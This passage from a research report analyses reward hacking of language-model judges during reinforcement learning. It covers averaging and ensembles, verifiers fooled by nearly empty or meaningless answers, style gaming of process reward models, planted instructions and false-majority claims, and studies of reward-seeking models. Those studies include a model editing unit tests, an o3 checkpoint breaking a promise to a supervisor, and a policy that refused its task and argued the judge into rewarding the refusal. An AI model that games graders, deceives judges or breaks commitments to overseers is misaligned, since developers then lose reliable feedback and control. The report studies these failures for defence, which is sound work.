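Here $q(y)$ is the response's true quality, and $b(y)$ is the judge's systematic error, the amount by which it overrates that response on average (negative if it underrates it). The random noise $\varepsilon_j(y)$ has an average of zero and a variance of $\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ judgements gives

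$$\bar S(y)=q(y)+b(y)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j(y).$$

If the noise is independent across judgements, the last term has variance $k\sigma^2/k^2=\sigma^2/k$, so averaging sixteen judgements cuts the noise's standard deviation to a quarter of its value for a single judgement. Every judgement contains the same $b(y)$, so the average contains it too, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' results on right-or-wrong problems, where voting barely helped.

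Some systematic errors do no harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a judge that adds the same constant to every score still ranks responses correctly. GRPO also cancels any error common to all responses to one prompt, because it subtracts the group's average score. An error does harm only when the judge overrates some response more than the alternatives and the policy can write that response. Wahi describes a system that revised its own prompt by keeping the rewrites that scored well. After one rewrite adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

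Longer reasoning, unlike voting, can change $b(y)$ itself. A judge that adds up 5 + 8 + 28 before grading may stop accepting 31 as the answer, but its reasoning may also lead it to a mistake. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that neither written reasoning nor majority voting reliably protects judges from a known flaw, and that both can make it worse.

### An exploit worth 2 against an honest answer worth 6

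The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements. A policy can write an honest answer worth 6 or an exploit worth 2. Each judgement has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The judge is right about the honest answer on average but overrates the exploit by $b$. With $k$ judgements of each response, the exploit's lead over the honest answer has mean $2+b-6=b-4$ and variance $4/k+4/k=8/k$, so the exploit wins with probability

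$$\Phi\!\left((b-4)\sqrt{k/8}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

| Judgements averaged | Exploit overrated by 3 | Overrated by 4 | Overrated by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| 16 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| 64 | 0.2% | 50% | 99.8% |

With an error of 3, the exploit's average score is 5, below the honest answer's 6, and more votes nearly eliminate its chance of winning. With an error of 5, its average is 7, and more votes make it nearly certain to win. More votes make the judge more consistent in both cases, but this helps only when its average ranking is right.

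The difference between the two exploits is greater in larger groups. If the policy writes seven honest answers and one exploit, the exploit overrated by 5 ranks first 24% of the time with one judgement per response and 71% of the time with sixteen. For the exploit overrated by 3, the chance falls from 6% to 0.2%.

A training run is less sensitive to the number of votes than a single selection is, because the run repeats the comparison thousands of times and averages out much of the noise. Even with one noisy vote, an exploit with an average score of 7 beats honest answers more often than it loses to them, so the policy drifts towards it. Extra votes mainly speed up this drift, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which is smaller when the scores are less noisy. In the group of eight, the exploit's expected advantage is about 0.4 with one vote and about 1.4 with sixteen.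 For the exploit with an average score of 5, the figures are about -0.4 and -1.4.

Majority votes on accept-or-reject verdicts also change the average reward. If a judge accepts an exploit 40% of the time, a majority of fifteen votes will accept it only 21% of the time. If the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the majority will accept it 79% of the time.

### Several judges with the same blind spots

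Different judges have different systematic errors, so averaging across judges can cancel some of $b(y)$. How much depends on how far the errors coincide. Suppose $m$ evaluators have errors $e_1,\dots,e_m$, each with variance $s^2$ over the responses a policy might write, and any two errors have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean error is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by $m^2$. There are $m$ variances of $s^2$ and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $rs^2$:

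$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{ms^2+m(m-1)rs^2}{m^2}=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right).$$

As $m$ grows, this falls towards $rs^2$. Repeated votes from one judge are a special case, in which the shared part of the error is $b(y)$ and the limit is the variance of $b(y)$ across responses.

The formula also gives the number of independent judges that would do as well as the panel. This number is $m/(1+(m-1)r)$, which never exceeds $1/r$. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated it for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, and Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones and limits a panel of any size with that correlation to about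 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%.

Some of that correlation may come from the labels. People often disagree on these items, and if the human majority is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is counted as making the same error. But other panels also made correlated errors, to different degrees. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to label products for online shops. The panel outperformed each of its members but was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across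 families, so rewording the prompt for the same model adds less than using a different model.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that a developer cannot use the judges' scores to detect a shared error without some outside measure of quality or further assumptions. If every judge gives a response a 7, its true quality may be 7, or it may be 2 with every judge overrating it by 5. Disagreement between judges measures only the errors that averaging would reduce, so it can be low even when the shared error is large.

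The proof also affects experiments that use a gold judge in place of true quality, because an independent mistake by the gold judge looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges under test. Afrin and Shihab compared two learned models that could each have served as the gold judge. The rank correlation between them was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank responses in opposite orders.

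### Errors among the highest scores

Variance describes the typical error, but best-of-n selection and training both favour the responses with the highest scores, where large errors collect. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, Afrin and Shihab show that the winner among $K$ responses exceeds its true quality by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

on average, apart from any error common to the whole prompt. Here $v$ is the variance of the averaged error when the errors are normal. The bound grows slowly with $K$, but shared errors limit how far extra judges can lower it. With Kohli's correlation of 0.391, nine judges choosing among 93 responses have the same bound as one judge choosing among eight. Even an unlimited number of judges would reach that bound at about 200 responses. (The bound is a ceiling on what search can gain from the errors, and the actual gain may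 be much smaller.)

The test on real models mildly favoured ensembles. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five judges gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using single judges, and the average score overstated the quality of the selected answers less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers. The theory does not extend to full policy training, where the errors the policy is exposed to can change as it learns.

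Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, drop the assumption of well-behaved errors. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at quantile $u$ of the judge's scores, so that $u=0.99$ means scoring above 99% of responses to the same prompt. The average quality of the winner among $N$ responses is then

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du.$$

The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ concentrates near $u=1$. With 64 responses, nearly half of its weight lies above the 99th percentile, so a flaw that affects only the top 1% of scores can determine which response wins, even if it barely changes a benchmark result.

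The quality of the top-scoring response depends on how often the judge makes very large errors. Gui and colleagues model the score as true quality, which has a fixed maximum, plus an independent error. If the errors are normally distributed, picking from more responses keeps raising quality towards that maximum. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, quality levels off. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t-distribution, extreme scores eventually reflect the error more than the response, and the average quality of the winner falls back to that of a random pick. It can fall even lower, even with normal errors, if the judge's errors vary most on bad responses, because the highest scores then come from bad responses that the judge greatly overrated.

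Extra votes affect systematic error and noise differently, though these results don't separate the two. If judgement noise is normally distributed and a few responses have a very large systematic error $b(y)$, voting shrinks the noise and gives those few responses more influence over which response ranks first, even as the overall ranking improves.

Such failures were rare in real data. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using up to 32 responses per prompt and without training a policy. In 59 of the 65 model-task combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were right more often than average. All six exceptions were in Python programming. One reward model did best when choosing between two programs, and its correctness was 5.9 points lower when choosing among 32. Another, with 340 billion parameters, did worse than a random pick even when choosing between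 two. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the new tail measure at predicting where limiting the number of responses would help.

### The argument that stronger evaluation opens new exploits

The argument rests on several premises that could be true or false separately, and the sources support them unequally.

The response being evaluated can influence everything a reasoning judge writes before its verdict, which gives a policy more to exploit than when the judge writes only a single letter. Reasoning may therefore create more exploits than it removes, but this is an inference. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* provides the closest direct support, stating that prompting a judge to reason can worsen its known flaw.

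More votes also give finer scores, which can guide the policy towards whatever flaws remain. This is an inference from arithmetic like that in the illustration. With coarse scores, two exploits may tie, so training favours neither. Once the judge's scores separate them, training favours the more convincing one. Lyu and colleagues saw a related process, though they did not vary the number of votes. In six of their runs, a second exploit took hold after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often.

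A stronger judge may also postpone failure for longer than most experiments last. Lyu and colleagues calculate an exploit's exposure, which is the expected number of times per training step that the starting policy produces the exploit and the judge accepts it. The number of steps before exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. If a judge accepted an exploit a tenth as often, exploitation would therefore begin about ten times later, and a run of 300 steps could end long before then. Applying this result to judges with more inference-time compute is again an inference, though Liu and colleagues do state that their policies found ways to deceive strong judges "given sufficient training".

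The remaining premise is that other strong judges share the flaws that survive in any one strong judge. Parts of this appear in the sources. Liu and colleagues report that a policy based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 can discover patterns that fool much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. In their survey, Wang and colleagues propose, as part of a hypothesis, that policies and evaluators that adapt to each other often converge on "shared blind spots".

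Neither shows that the surviving flaws are shared more widely than the ones extra compute removes, but the correlation formula suggests it. Compare the error of an $m$-judge average with that of one more judge, equally correlated with the rest. The correlation between the two is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/m}}.$$

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r=0.391$, the error of an average of nine judges has a correlation of 0.58 with the error of a judge outside the average. This correlation approaches 0.63 as more judges are added. Averaging removes the errors specific to each judge, so the remaining error is smaller but more correlated with other judges' errors.

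Only the premise about extra text implies that the stronger judge has new flaws. The other premises concern how fast the policy reaches a flaw, when the damage becomes visible, and who else it deceives, so they could all hold for a judge with strictly fewer flaws than its predecessor.

### The argument that it leaves less to exploit

Extra compute does remove some errors, which supports the opposing case. In the illustration, an exploit overrated by 3 is a real threat to a judge that gives one noisy verdict, but almost no threat to a judge that averages sixteen. If reasoning reduces the error from 5 to 3, the policy learns to avoid an exploit it would otherwise have learned. Most of the combinations that Gui and colleagues tested had no failure among the highest scores. Gao and colleagues also found in 2022 that larger proxy reward models led to less loss of quality from overoptimisation.

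However, larger reward models are not always better at resisting exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models, from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good response and one designed to earn undeserved reward. Depending on the model, the good response scored higher in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and every model had at least one weak category. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

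Exploits can also become too hard to find. A policy cannot learn an exploit that it never produces, or one that the judge never rewards. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, natural exploits were so rare that only 19 of 174,760 responses from the base policy matched any of the 14 patterns studied. The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's fine-tuning data to observe exploitation. Even then, no pattern took hold in their main runs when the predicted number of accepted exploits was below about two per step. A judge that accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems was never exploited. If extra compute lowers acceptance rates that far, a flaw may remain in the judge without ever affecting the policy.

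Better rewards can also make it easier to earn reward honestly than by exploitation. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group. On easy problems, patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 did not spread, because the policy was already earning most of the available reward honestly. By inference, a stronger judge that recognises more of the correct answers would raise the group's average and leave an exploit with less of an advantage.

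Finer scores help honest improvement as much as they help exploits. Suppose the policy improves an honest answer from 6 to 7. The better version wins 64% of the time with one judgement of each and 92% of the time with sixteen, the same rates as for the exploit overrated by 5. An honest answer can then improve to 8 and overtake the exploit, which stays at 7 unless the policy finds a better one.

All of this assumes that the extra compute makes the judge less likely to accept the exploits a policy produces. Lyu and colleagues compared two related verifiers and found that the more accurate one was more exploitable because it accepted certain empty answers far more readily. Across their core runs, static accuracy was worse than guessing at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit. It scored 0.379 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5, while exposure scored 0.974.

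### Policies that learn to side with the grader

Both arguments so far assume that a policy finds an exploit by chance and then repeats it. A policy might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a grader normally rewards what the developers want, and a reward-seeking model then behaves like a well-intentioned one.

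The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If $f$ is one of the styles, the grader gap is

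$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when users prefer it}.$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The researchers described both preferences because a model told only the grader's might assume that users wanted the same thing. They repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership in place of users, and with a fictional European law as a control.

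The method was applied to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap grew during the run, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

A test of honesty showed the same trend. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a file-editing tool, and then can't finish the task without it. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often models broke the promise after training on each of two sets of documents. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty. The rate was 9% when they said that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. For an early checkpoint, the rates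 were 40% and 24%.

Learning to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the unit tests. On one of the style choices, the average grader gap was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues did not compare strong and weak graders, so their results don't show whether a stronger grader encourages reward-seeking. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. But the results do weaken the argument that a policy is unlikely to exploit flaws that take a lot of searching to find, because a policy that can infer what its grader rewards might go straight to a flaw that random sampling would almost never reach.

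A strong grader also makes a training run with little exploitation harder to interpret. Where the grader judges correctly, a reward-seeking policy earns full reward by doing honest work, so training has nothing to correct. Exploitation could then be rare during training even if the policy's good behaviour still depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

### What each premise predicts in a training run

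Some of these premises predict different results when a policy trains against a judge with more compute.

| Premise | Expected result with more compute for the judge | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning gives the policy more to influence | The policy finds exploits that work only when the judge reasons | The same exploits work equally well with reasoning off |
| Finer scores guide search | With more votes, exploits that outscore honest work spread in fewer steps | The number of votes has no effect on how fast they spread |
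| Failure takes longer to show | True quality peaks later, then falls | Quality stays level long after it has fallen under the weaker judge |
| Surviving flaws are shared | Other strong judges accept a larger share of the exploits that remain | Other judges reject them as often as exploits from the weaker judge's run |
| The judge has fewer flaws | It accepts a smaller share of wrong answers, even late in training | The share catches up with the weaker judge's |
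| Search costs more | Exploits with low exposure stay rare | Exploits appear much sooner than their exposure implies |
| Honest work becomes easier | True quality rises faster, especially on hard prompts | Exploits spread even where honest answers score higher |

The cleanest test of finer scores would keep the judge's weights fixed and change only the number of votes. A test for shared flaws needs human readers or a program that can check the answers, since a gold judge may have the same flaws. If the model is seeking reward, the grader gap should also grow during training, even in runs with very little exploitation.

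Two of the rival premises are that a stronger judge only delays exploitation and that it makes exploits too hard to find, in which case exploitation may never start. Under both, reward rises and exploits stay rare until the delayed exploitation begins. If one exploit takes hold at step 150, another with a tenth of the exposure should appear at around step 1,500, so a 300-step run could not distinguish the two premises.

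## Weaknesses specific to judges that generate text

A judge receives its instructions, the task and the response as one sequence of text. Its training encourages it to follow the instructions and only assess the response, but nothing in its design enforces the difference. Wording in the response can therefore change the verdict without making the response any better. For a judge that reasons first, let $x$ stand for the instructions and task, $y$ for the response, $c$ for the reasoning and $v$ for the verdict. Then

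$$P(v\mid x,y)=\sum_c P(c\mid x,y)\,P(v\mid c,x,y).$$

The response $y$ affects both steps, whereas an answer-only judge has only one.

Reasoning before giving a verdict can make a judge more accurate on average and still add a weakness. Suppose, with hypothetical numbers, that the reasoning misses the error in 5% of typical wrong answers, and the judge accepts all of these. When the reasoning finds the error, the judge still accepts the answer 2% of the time. It therefore accepts 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%, of typical wrong answers, compared with 10% for a judge that gives only a verdict. But if the policy learns to write wrong answers that derail the reasoning 60% of the time, the judge will accept about 61% of them.

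*From Accuracy to Robustness*, by Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), reproduces a case from maths training in which the policy's answer contained no number. In its reasoning, the judge took the number from the reference answer, treated it as the policy's own and concluded that the two were equal.

### Rules, models and a hybrid

Huang and colleagues asked whether a more accurate verifier is better for training models. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four maths training sets and had GPT-4o label whether each matched the reference answer. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000 answers, some from a science dataset.

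A rule-based verifier compares an answer with the reference using hand-written rules. The answers it accepts are almost always correct, but it also rejects some correct answers. For example, rules rejected 45° when the reference was π/4. Hugging Face's rule-based verifier accepted about 95% of a strong 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's correct answers on the easier datasets and 88% on the hardest. This share was lower for stronger models, which solve more of the problems with complicated answers.

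The researchers then tested language models as verifiers on the answers that the rules had rejected. An off-the-shelf reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered 49% of the correct answers among them, and 68% of the answers it accepted were correct. For a 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 59% and 79%.

The hybrid verifier applies the rules first, and the model re-examines only the answers they reject. On DeepscaleR, the main training set, adding the 1.5-billion-parameter model raised recall from 93.5% to 96.8%, while the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 99.5% to 98.6%. Because the model can overturn only rejections, the only new errors it can introduce are wrong answers accepted as correct, which a policy can exploit.

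### More accurate on the test set, worse in training

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, with GRPO, using 1,024 problems per step, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, they had GPT-4o re-mark answers to 1,000 training problems so they could see when the reward stopped reflecting correct work.

To improve the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, they also had it judge each answer in a new set several times, then fine-tuned it on about 20,000 judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On the answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) from 68% to 73%. A third model in the comparison, general-verifier, came from another research group. It has the same number of parameters and also reasons before its verdict, but it was much more accurate, with a recall of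 86% and a precision of 90%.

| Source of reward | Maths, trained on DeepscaleR | Maths, trained on Skywork-OR1 | Science, trained on WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and off-the-shelf verifier | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Rules and general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rules and fine-tuned verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

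The maths scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the science score is accuracy on a set of graduate-level questions. The off-the-shelf verifier gained 2.3 points over rules alone and increased training time by about a quarter. The fine-tuned verifier lost most of that gain on DeepscaleR and did worse than rules alone on the other two datasets.

Even these scores overstate the fine-tuned verifier's performance, because the maths figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. On DeepscaleR, the verifier's reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's scores after about 450 steps. The policy had started to submit nearly empty answers or long strings of meaningless text. By the end of the run, the policy's real accuracy had collapsed. Reward and correctness diverged in the same way after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on WebInstruct.

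Static accuracy did not predict how well a verifier worked in training. Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate but less effective for training, while general-verifier was even more accurate and showed no sign of exploitation. The researchers therefore tested the verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer to 471 problems. On average, the fine-tuned verifier accepted 18.8% of these answers, the off-the-shelf version 12.3% and general-verifier 7.7%.

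That ordering fits the training results, but the acceptance rates for the two kinds of answer that the policy actually used fit less well. Fine-tuning raised acceptance of nearly empty answers from 23.6% to 29.5% but lowered acceptance of meaningless text from 20.8% to 10.6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find the off-the-shelf verifier's flaws. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same policy found answers of the same kinds when it trained against the fine-tuned verifier. A longer run against the off-the-shelf verifier might have ended the same way. Lyu and colleagues found that the delay before exploitation is inversely proportional to exposure, so if the verifiers differed only in how often they accepted nearly empty answers, exploitation would have begun at around step 560 with the off-the-shelf verifier, compared with step 450 with the fine-tuned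 one.

The two verifiers also had different prompts. In the static tests, the off-the-shelf verifier's prompt contained only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. The fine-tuned verifier's prompt added the problem and omitted that instruction. If the training runs used these prompts too, some of the damage may have come from the prompt rather than from fine-tuning.

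### Judges that answer directly

Huang and colleagues found that xVerify, a language model trained to give its verdict directly, was much more resistant to deceptive answers. They call it a discriminative verifier; in this report's terms, it is an answer-only judge. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted 0.4% of the deceptive answers and its half-billion-parameter version 0.1%. In a 550-step training run with the 3-billion-parameter version, the reward never exceeded GPT-4o's marks by more than 0.004. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, reached 21.7% and was still rising at the end. The run with rules alone scored 15.3% at its best checkpoint, and the run with the off-the-shelf verifier 20.4%.

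They offer two explanations. A direct verdict leaves no reasoning for the response to influence, and training only on right-or-wrong labels may teach a verifier to ignore superficial wording. The experiment can't separate the effects of the two because xVerify also had different training data. General-verifier does reason, yet a run of this kind with it showed no visible exploitation.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* traces the collapse of a training run to a 72-billion-parameter judge that kept rewarding answers with no content. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On questions from many subjects, that judge accepted 51% of such answers on average, compared with 10.4% for GPT-4o and only 0.9% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. These are different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning, but o1's result shows that a judge that reasons can have very little of this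 weakness.

The two papers report opposite effects of model size. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the 7-billion-parameter version of the same judge was far less vulnerable, at 9%, than the 72-billion-parameter version. When Huang and colleagues tested the same two models on nearly empty answers, the smaller one accepted 8.3% and the larger one 0.4%. Differences in the prompt may again explain the conflicting results. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* found that removing the question from the judge's prompt made it much less vulnerable, and Huang and colleagues left the question out for models without verifier training. A large model that sees the question may be more likely to solve the problem itself and fail to check whether the response did.

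### Exploitation without any written reasoning

Reward models that don't write out their reasoning can also be exploited. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models that output only a numerical score for each step of a solution. They used GRPO to train 1.5-billion-parameter policies on AIME 2024 problems, with the step scores as the only reward. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

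The two reward models in the experiment failed in different ways. Qwen's model, with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers took the lowest step score as the reward for the whole solution:

$$R=\min(r_1,\dots,r_n).$$

When the reward is the lowest score among a solution's steps, adding a step can lower the reward but never raise it, so the safest solution is a single step that contains nothing to get wrong. Within 100 training steps, the reward jumped to 1.0. The policy settled on one introductory sentence with no mathematics in it, and its accuracy was zero.

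The other reward model, Skywork's, estimates the chance of success after each step, and its last estimate was used as the reward. With this reward, the policy learned to write elaborate but faulty solutions. Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect of style by rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so 43% of the gain came from style. On ordinary solutions, rephrasing had changed the scores of a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average, so a test before training would have given little warning.

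The problems were so hard for this policy that it could earn almost no reward honestly. Lyu and colleagues also saw exploitation under this condition. The reward models had no reference answers, whereas every verifier that Huang and colleagues tested did. The lack of reference answers may matter as much as whether a reward model writes text. Tiwari and colleagues did not vary the compute used for each score, so their result concerns step scoring, not inference-time scaling.

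### Bias in judges that reason

Without a reference answer, a judge may give weight to things unrelated to quality. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and the original Llama 3.3 with a version trained to reason like R1. GPT-4o was the fifth judge. The models chose between two responses on four preference datasets, and among ten options on questions in maths, chemistry, history and psychology. The researchers then either moved the correct answer to a different position or added a false claim that most people preferred a wrong answer, a false expert endorsement or an irrelevant sentence.

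The paper concludes that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to claims about the majority, but most of its figures show the opposite. Across the four preference datasets, such claims lowered accuracy by an average of 21 points for R1 and 33 for V3. The reasoning version of Llama lost 28 points, and the original lost 37. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason, lost only 7, so differences between model families were at least as large as the effect of reasoning. On factual questions, these claims had little effect on average, but false expert endorsements lowered accuracy more, cutting R1's in chemistry from 91% to 78% and V3's from 51% to 20%.

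Small differences in this study mean little, because R1 scored 76% on the chemistry questions in one test and 91% in another, with nothing misleading added in either.

The most distinctive finding by Wang, Lou and colleagues is what they call superficial reflection bias. On one preference dataset, R1 picked the better response 85% of the time when it came second and 60% when it came first. They suspected that R1 had learned from its training data to expect deliberation before a conclusion, which made the later response look more considered. When they separated the two responses with a phrase that imitated deliberation, the preference for the later one grew. But V3, which did not reason before its verdict, had a stronger form of the same bias, at 93% and 39%. The cause is therefore more likely to be the DeepSeek models' shared training data than reasoning before a verdict.

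They tried three remedies on one preference dataset and the chemistry questions: a prompt that warned about the specific biases, a general instruction to check for bias, and five worked examples for each bias. The table gives the average accuracy of all five judges.

| Test | No remedy | Specific warning | Self-check | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, preferences | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
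| False majority, chemistry | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |
| False expert, preferences | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| False expert, chemistry | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Better response first, preferences | 70% | 68% | 69% | 65% |
| Better response second, preferences | 74% | 74% | 78% | 69% |

The self-check was the most consistent remedy on factual questions, and it raised R1's accuracy under a false majority from 81% to 92%. None of the three remedies reduced position bias much, and the worked examples made it worse.

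The largest gains in the table may not carry over to training. The false claims always supported a wrong answer, so a judge could score well by rejecting whatever the majority or the expert had supposedly endorsed. With worked examples, accuracy reached 74% when a false majority was claimed, although the same judges had scored only 64% with no claim. A judge that had learned to distrust every such claim would also mark down good responses that mentioned one.

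These tests also used phrases that the researchers wrote, whereas a policy in training has to discover its own. Liu and colleagues' policies did this when they found a deceptive strategy that worked on reasoning judges.

### Whether longer reasoning resists manipulation

Other researchers have varied only how long the same model reasons. Most tested models that answer questions, not judges, but the situation is similar because part of the input comes from someone who gains if the model makes a mistake.

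In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI published the earliest of these results in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They tested o1-preview and o1-mini, the company's first reasoning models, without training them against any of the attacks. On maths problems with misleading instructions planted in the text, the attacks' success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. In another test, forty people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules. They needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest compute setting and about 23 at the highest.

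Longer reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear, because attackers could find requests that the rule did not clearly forbid. If the same holds for judges, extra reasoning should protect a verifier with a reference answer better than a judge of short stories, which has no precise standard to apply.

The improvement also held only on average. At each compute setting, Zaremba and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning with cases of median length. Attacks succeeded more often in the longest cases at every setting except the lowest, and the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops in those cases. This doesn't prove that long reasoning caused the failures, since a confusing input could both lengthen the reasoning and make a mistake more likely. The pattern still matters for training because a policy could learn to produce inputs that confuse the judge.

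In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled the length of the reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, one 32-billion-parameter model went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to ignoring about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed.

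The result reversed when the researchers examined the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20%. Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. If every token carries a risk of at least $p$, the chance that something goes wrong somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

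$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

If each token carries a one in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. But this measure counts a failure even if the model considers the planted instruction and then rejects it. A policy's reward normally depends only on the judge's verdict, so the final answer is the more relevant measure for training. The reversal still shows that longer reasoning gives misleading material more chances to enter, and the judge then has to recover from it.

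For judges specifically, *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that more compute reduced, but did not end, deception by an AI agent's stated reasoning.

To explain why the benefit varies so much, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps more when the model's training data resembles the manipulated input, because the model has to understand the input before it can apply its instructions to it. They tested this on models that interpret images. An explicit instruction to ignore misleading content made a model with extensive training against manipulated images much harder to attack, but did not help one without such training. A reasoning model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust.

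Nobody has tested this hypothesis on reward models, but it would mean that extra compute can't replace training on the kinds of response that policies produce. Such training can work well. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the researchers took the opening sentence of each of 20,000 solutions, labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The retrained judges accepted almost none of the contentless answers in the test, even though the added data contained none of them, and the 7-billion-parameter version still agreed closely with human markers. However, the test used a fixed list of answers, so no policy could search for new ones.

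## Training policies against judges that reason

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale published a comparison of answer-only and reasoning judges on open-ended tasks, with training runs of up to 1,200 steps. Policies trained against answer-only judges ended with poor gold scores, while the gold scores of policies trained against all but the smallest reasoning judges kept improving. The researchers read the most successful policy's outputs and found that it refused the task and gave arguments that led the judge to rate the refusal as correct.

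### The judges and the policies

The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers chose it partly because they could collect its reasoning as well as its scores. They avoided a Qwen gold judge because the smaller judges were all Qwen3 models, and using the same model family might have biased the comparison.

The gold judge gave scores from 0 to 9 to responses from Tulu 3, a public collection of prompts with responses from several models. The researchers instructed it to prioritize carrying out the user's request over helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, and to treat any response designed to manipulate the score as very poor. They added the rule about manipulation because policies in their preliminary runs had produced such responses.

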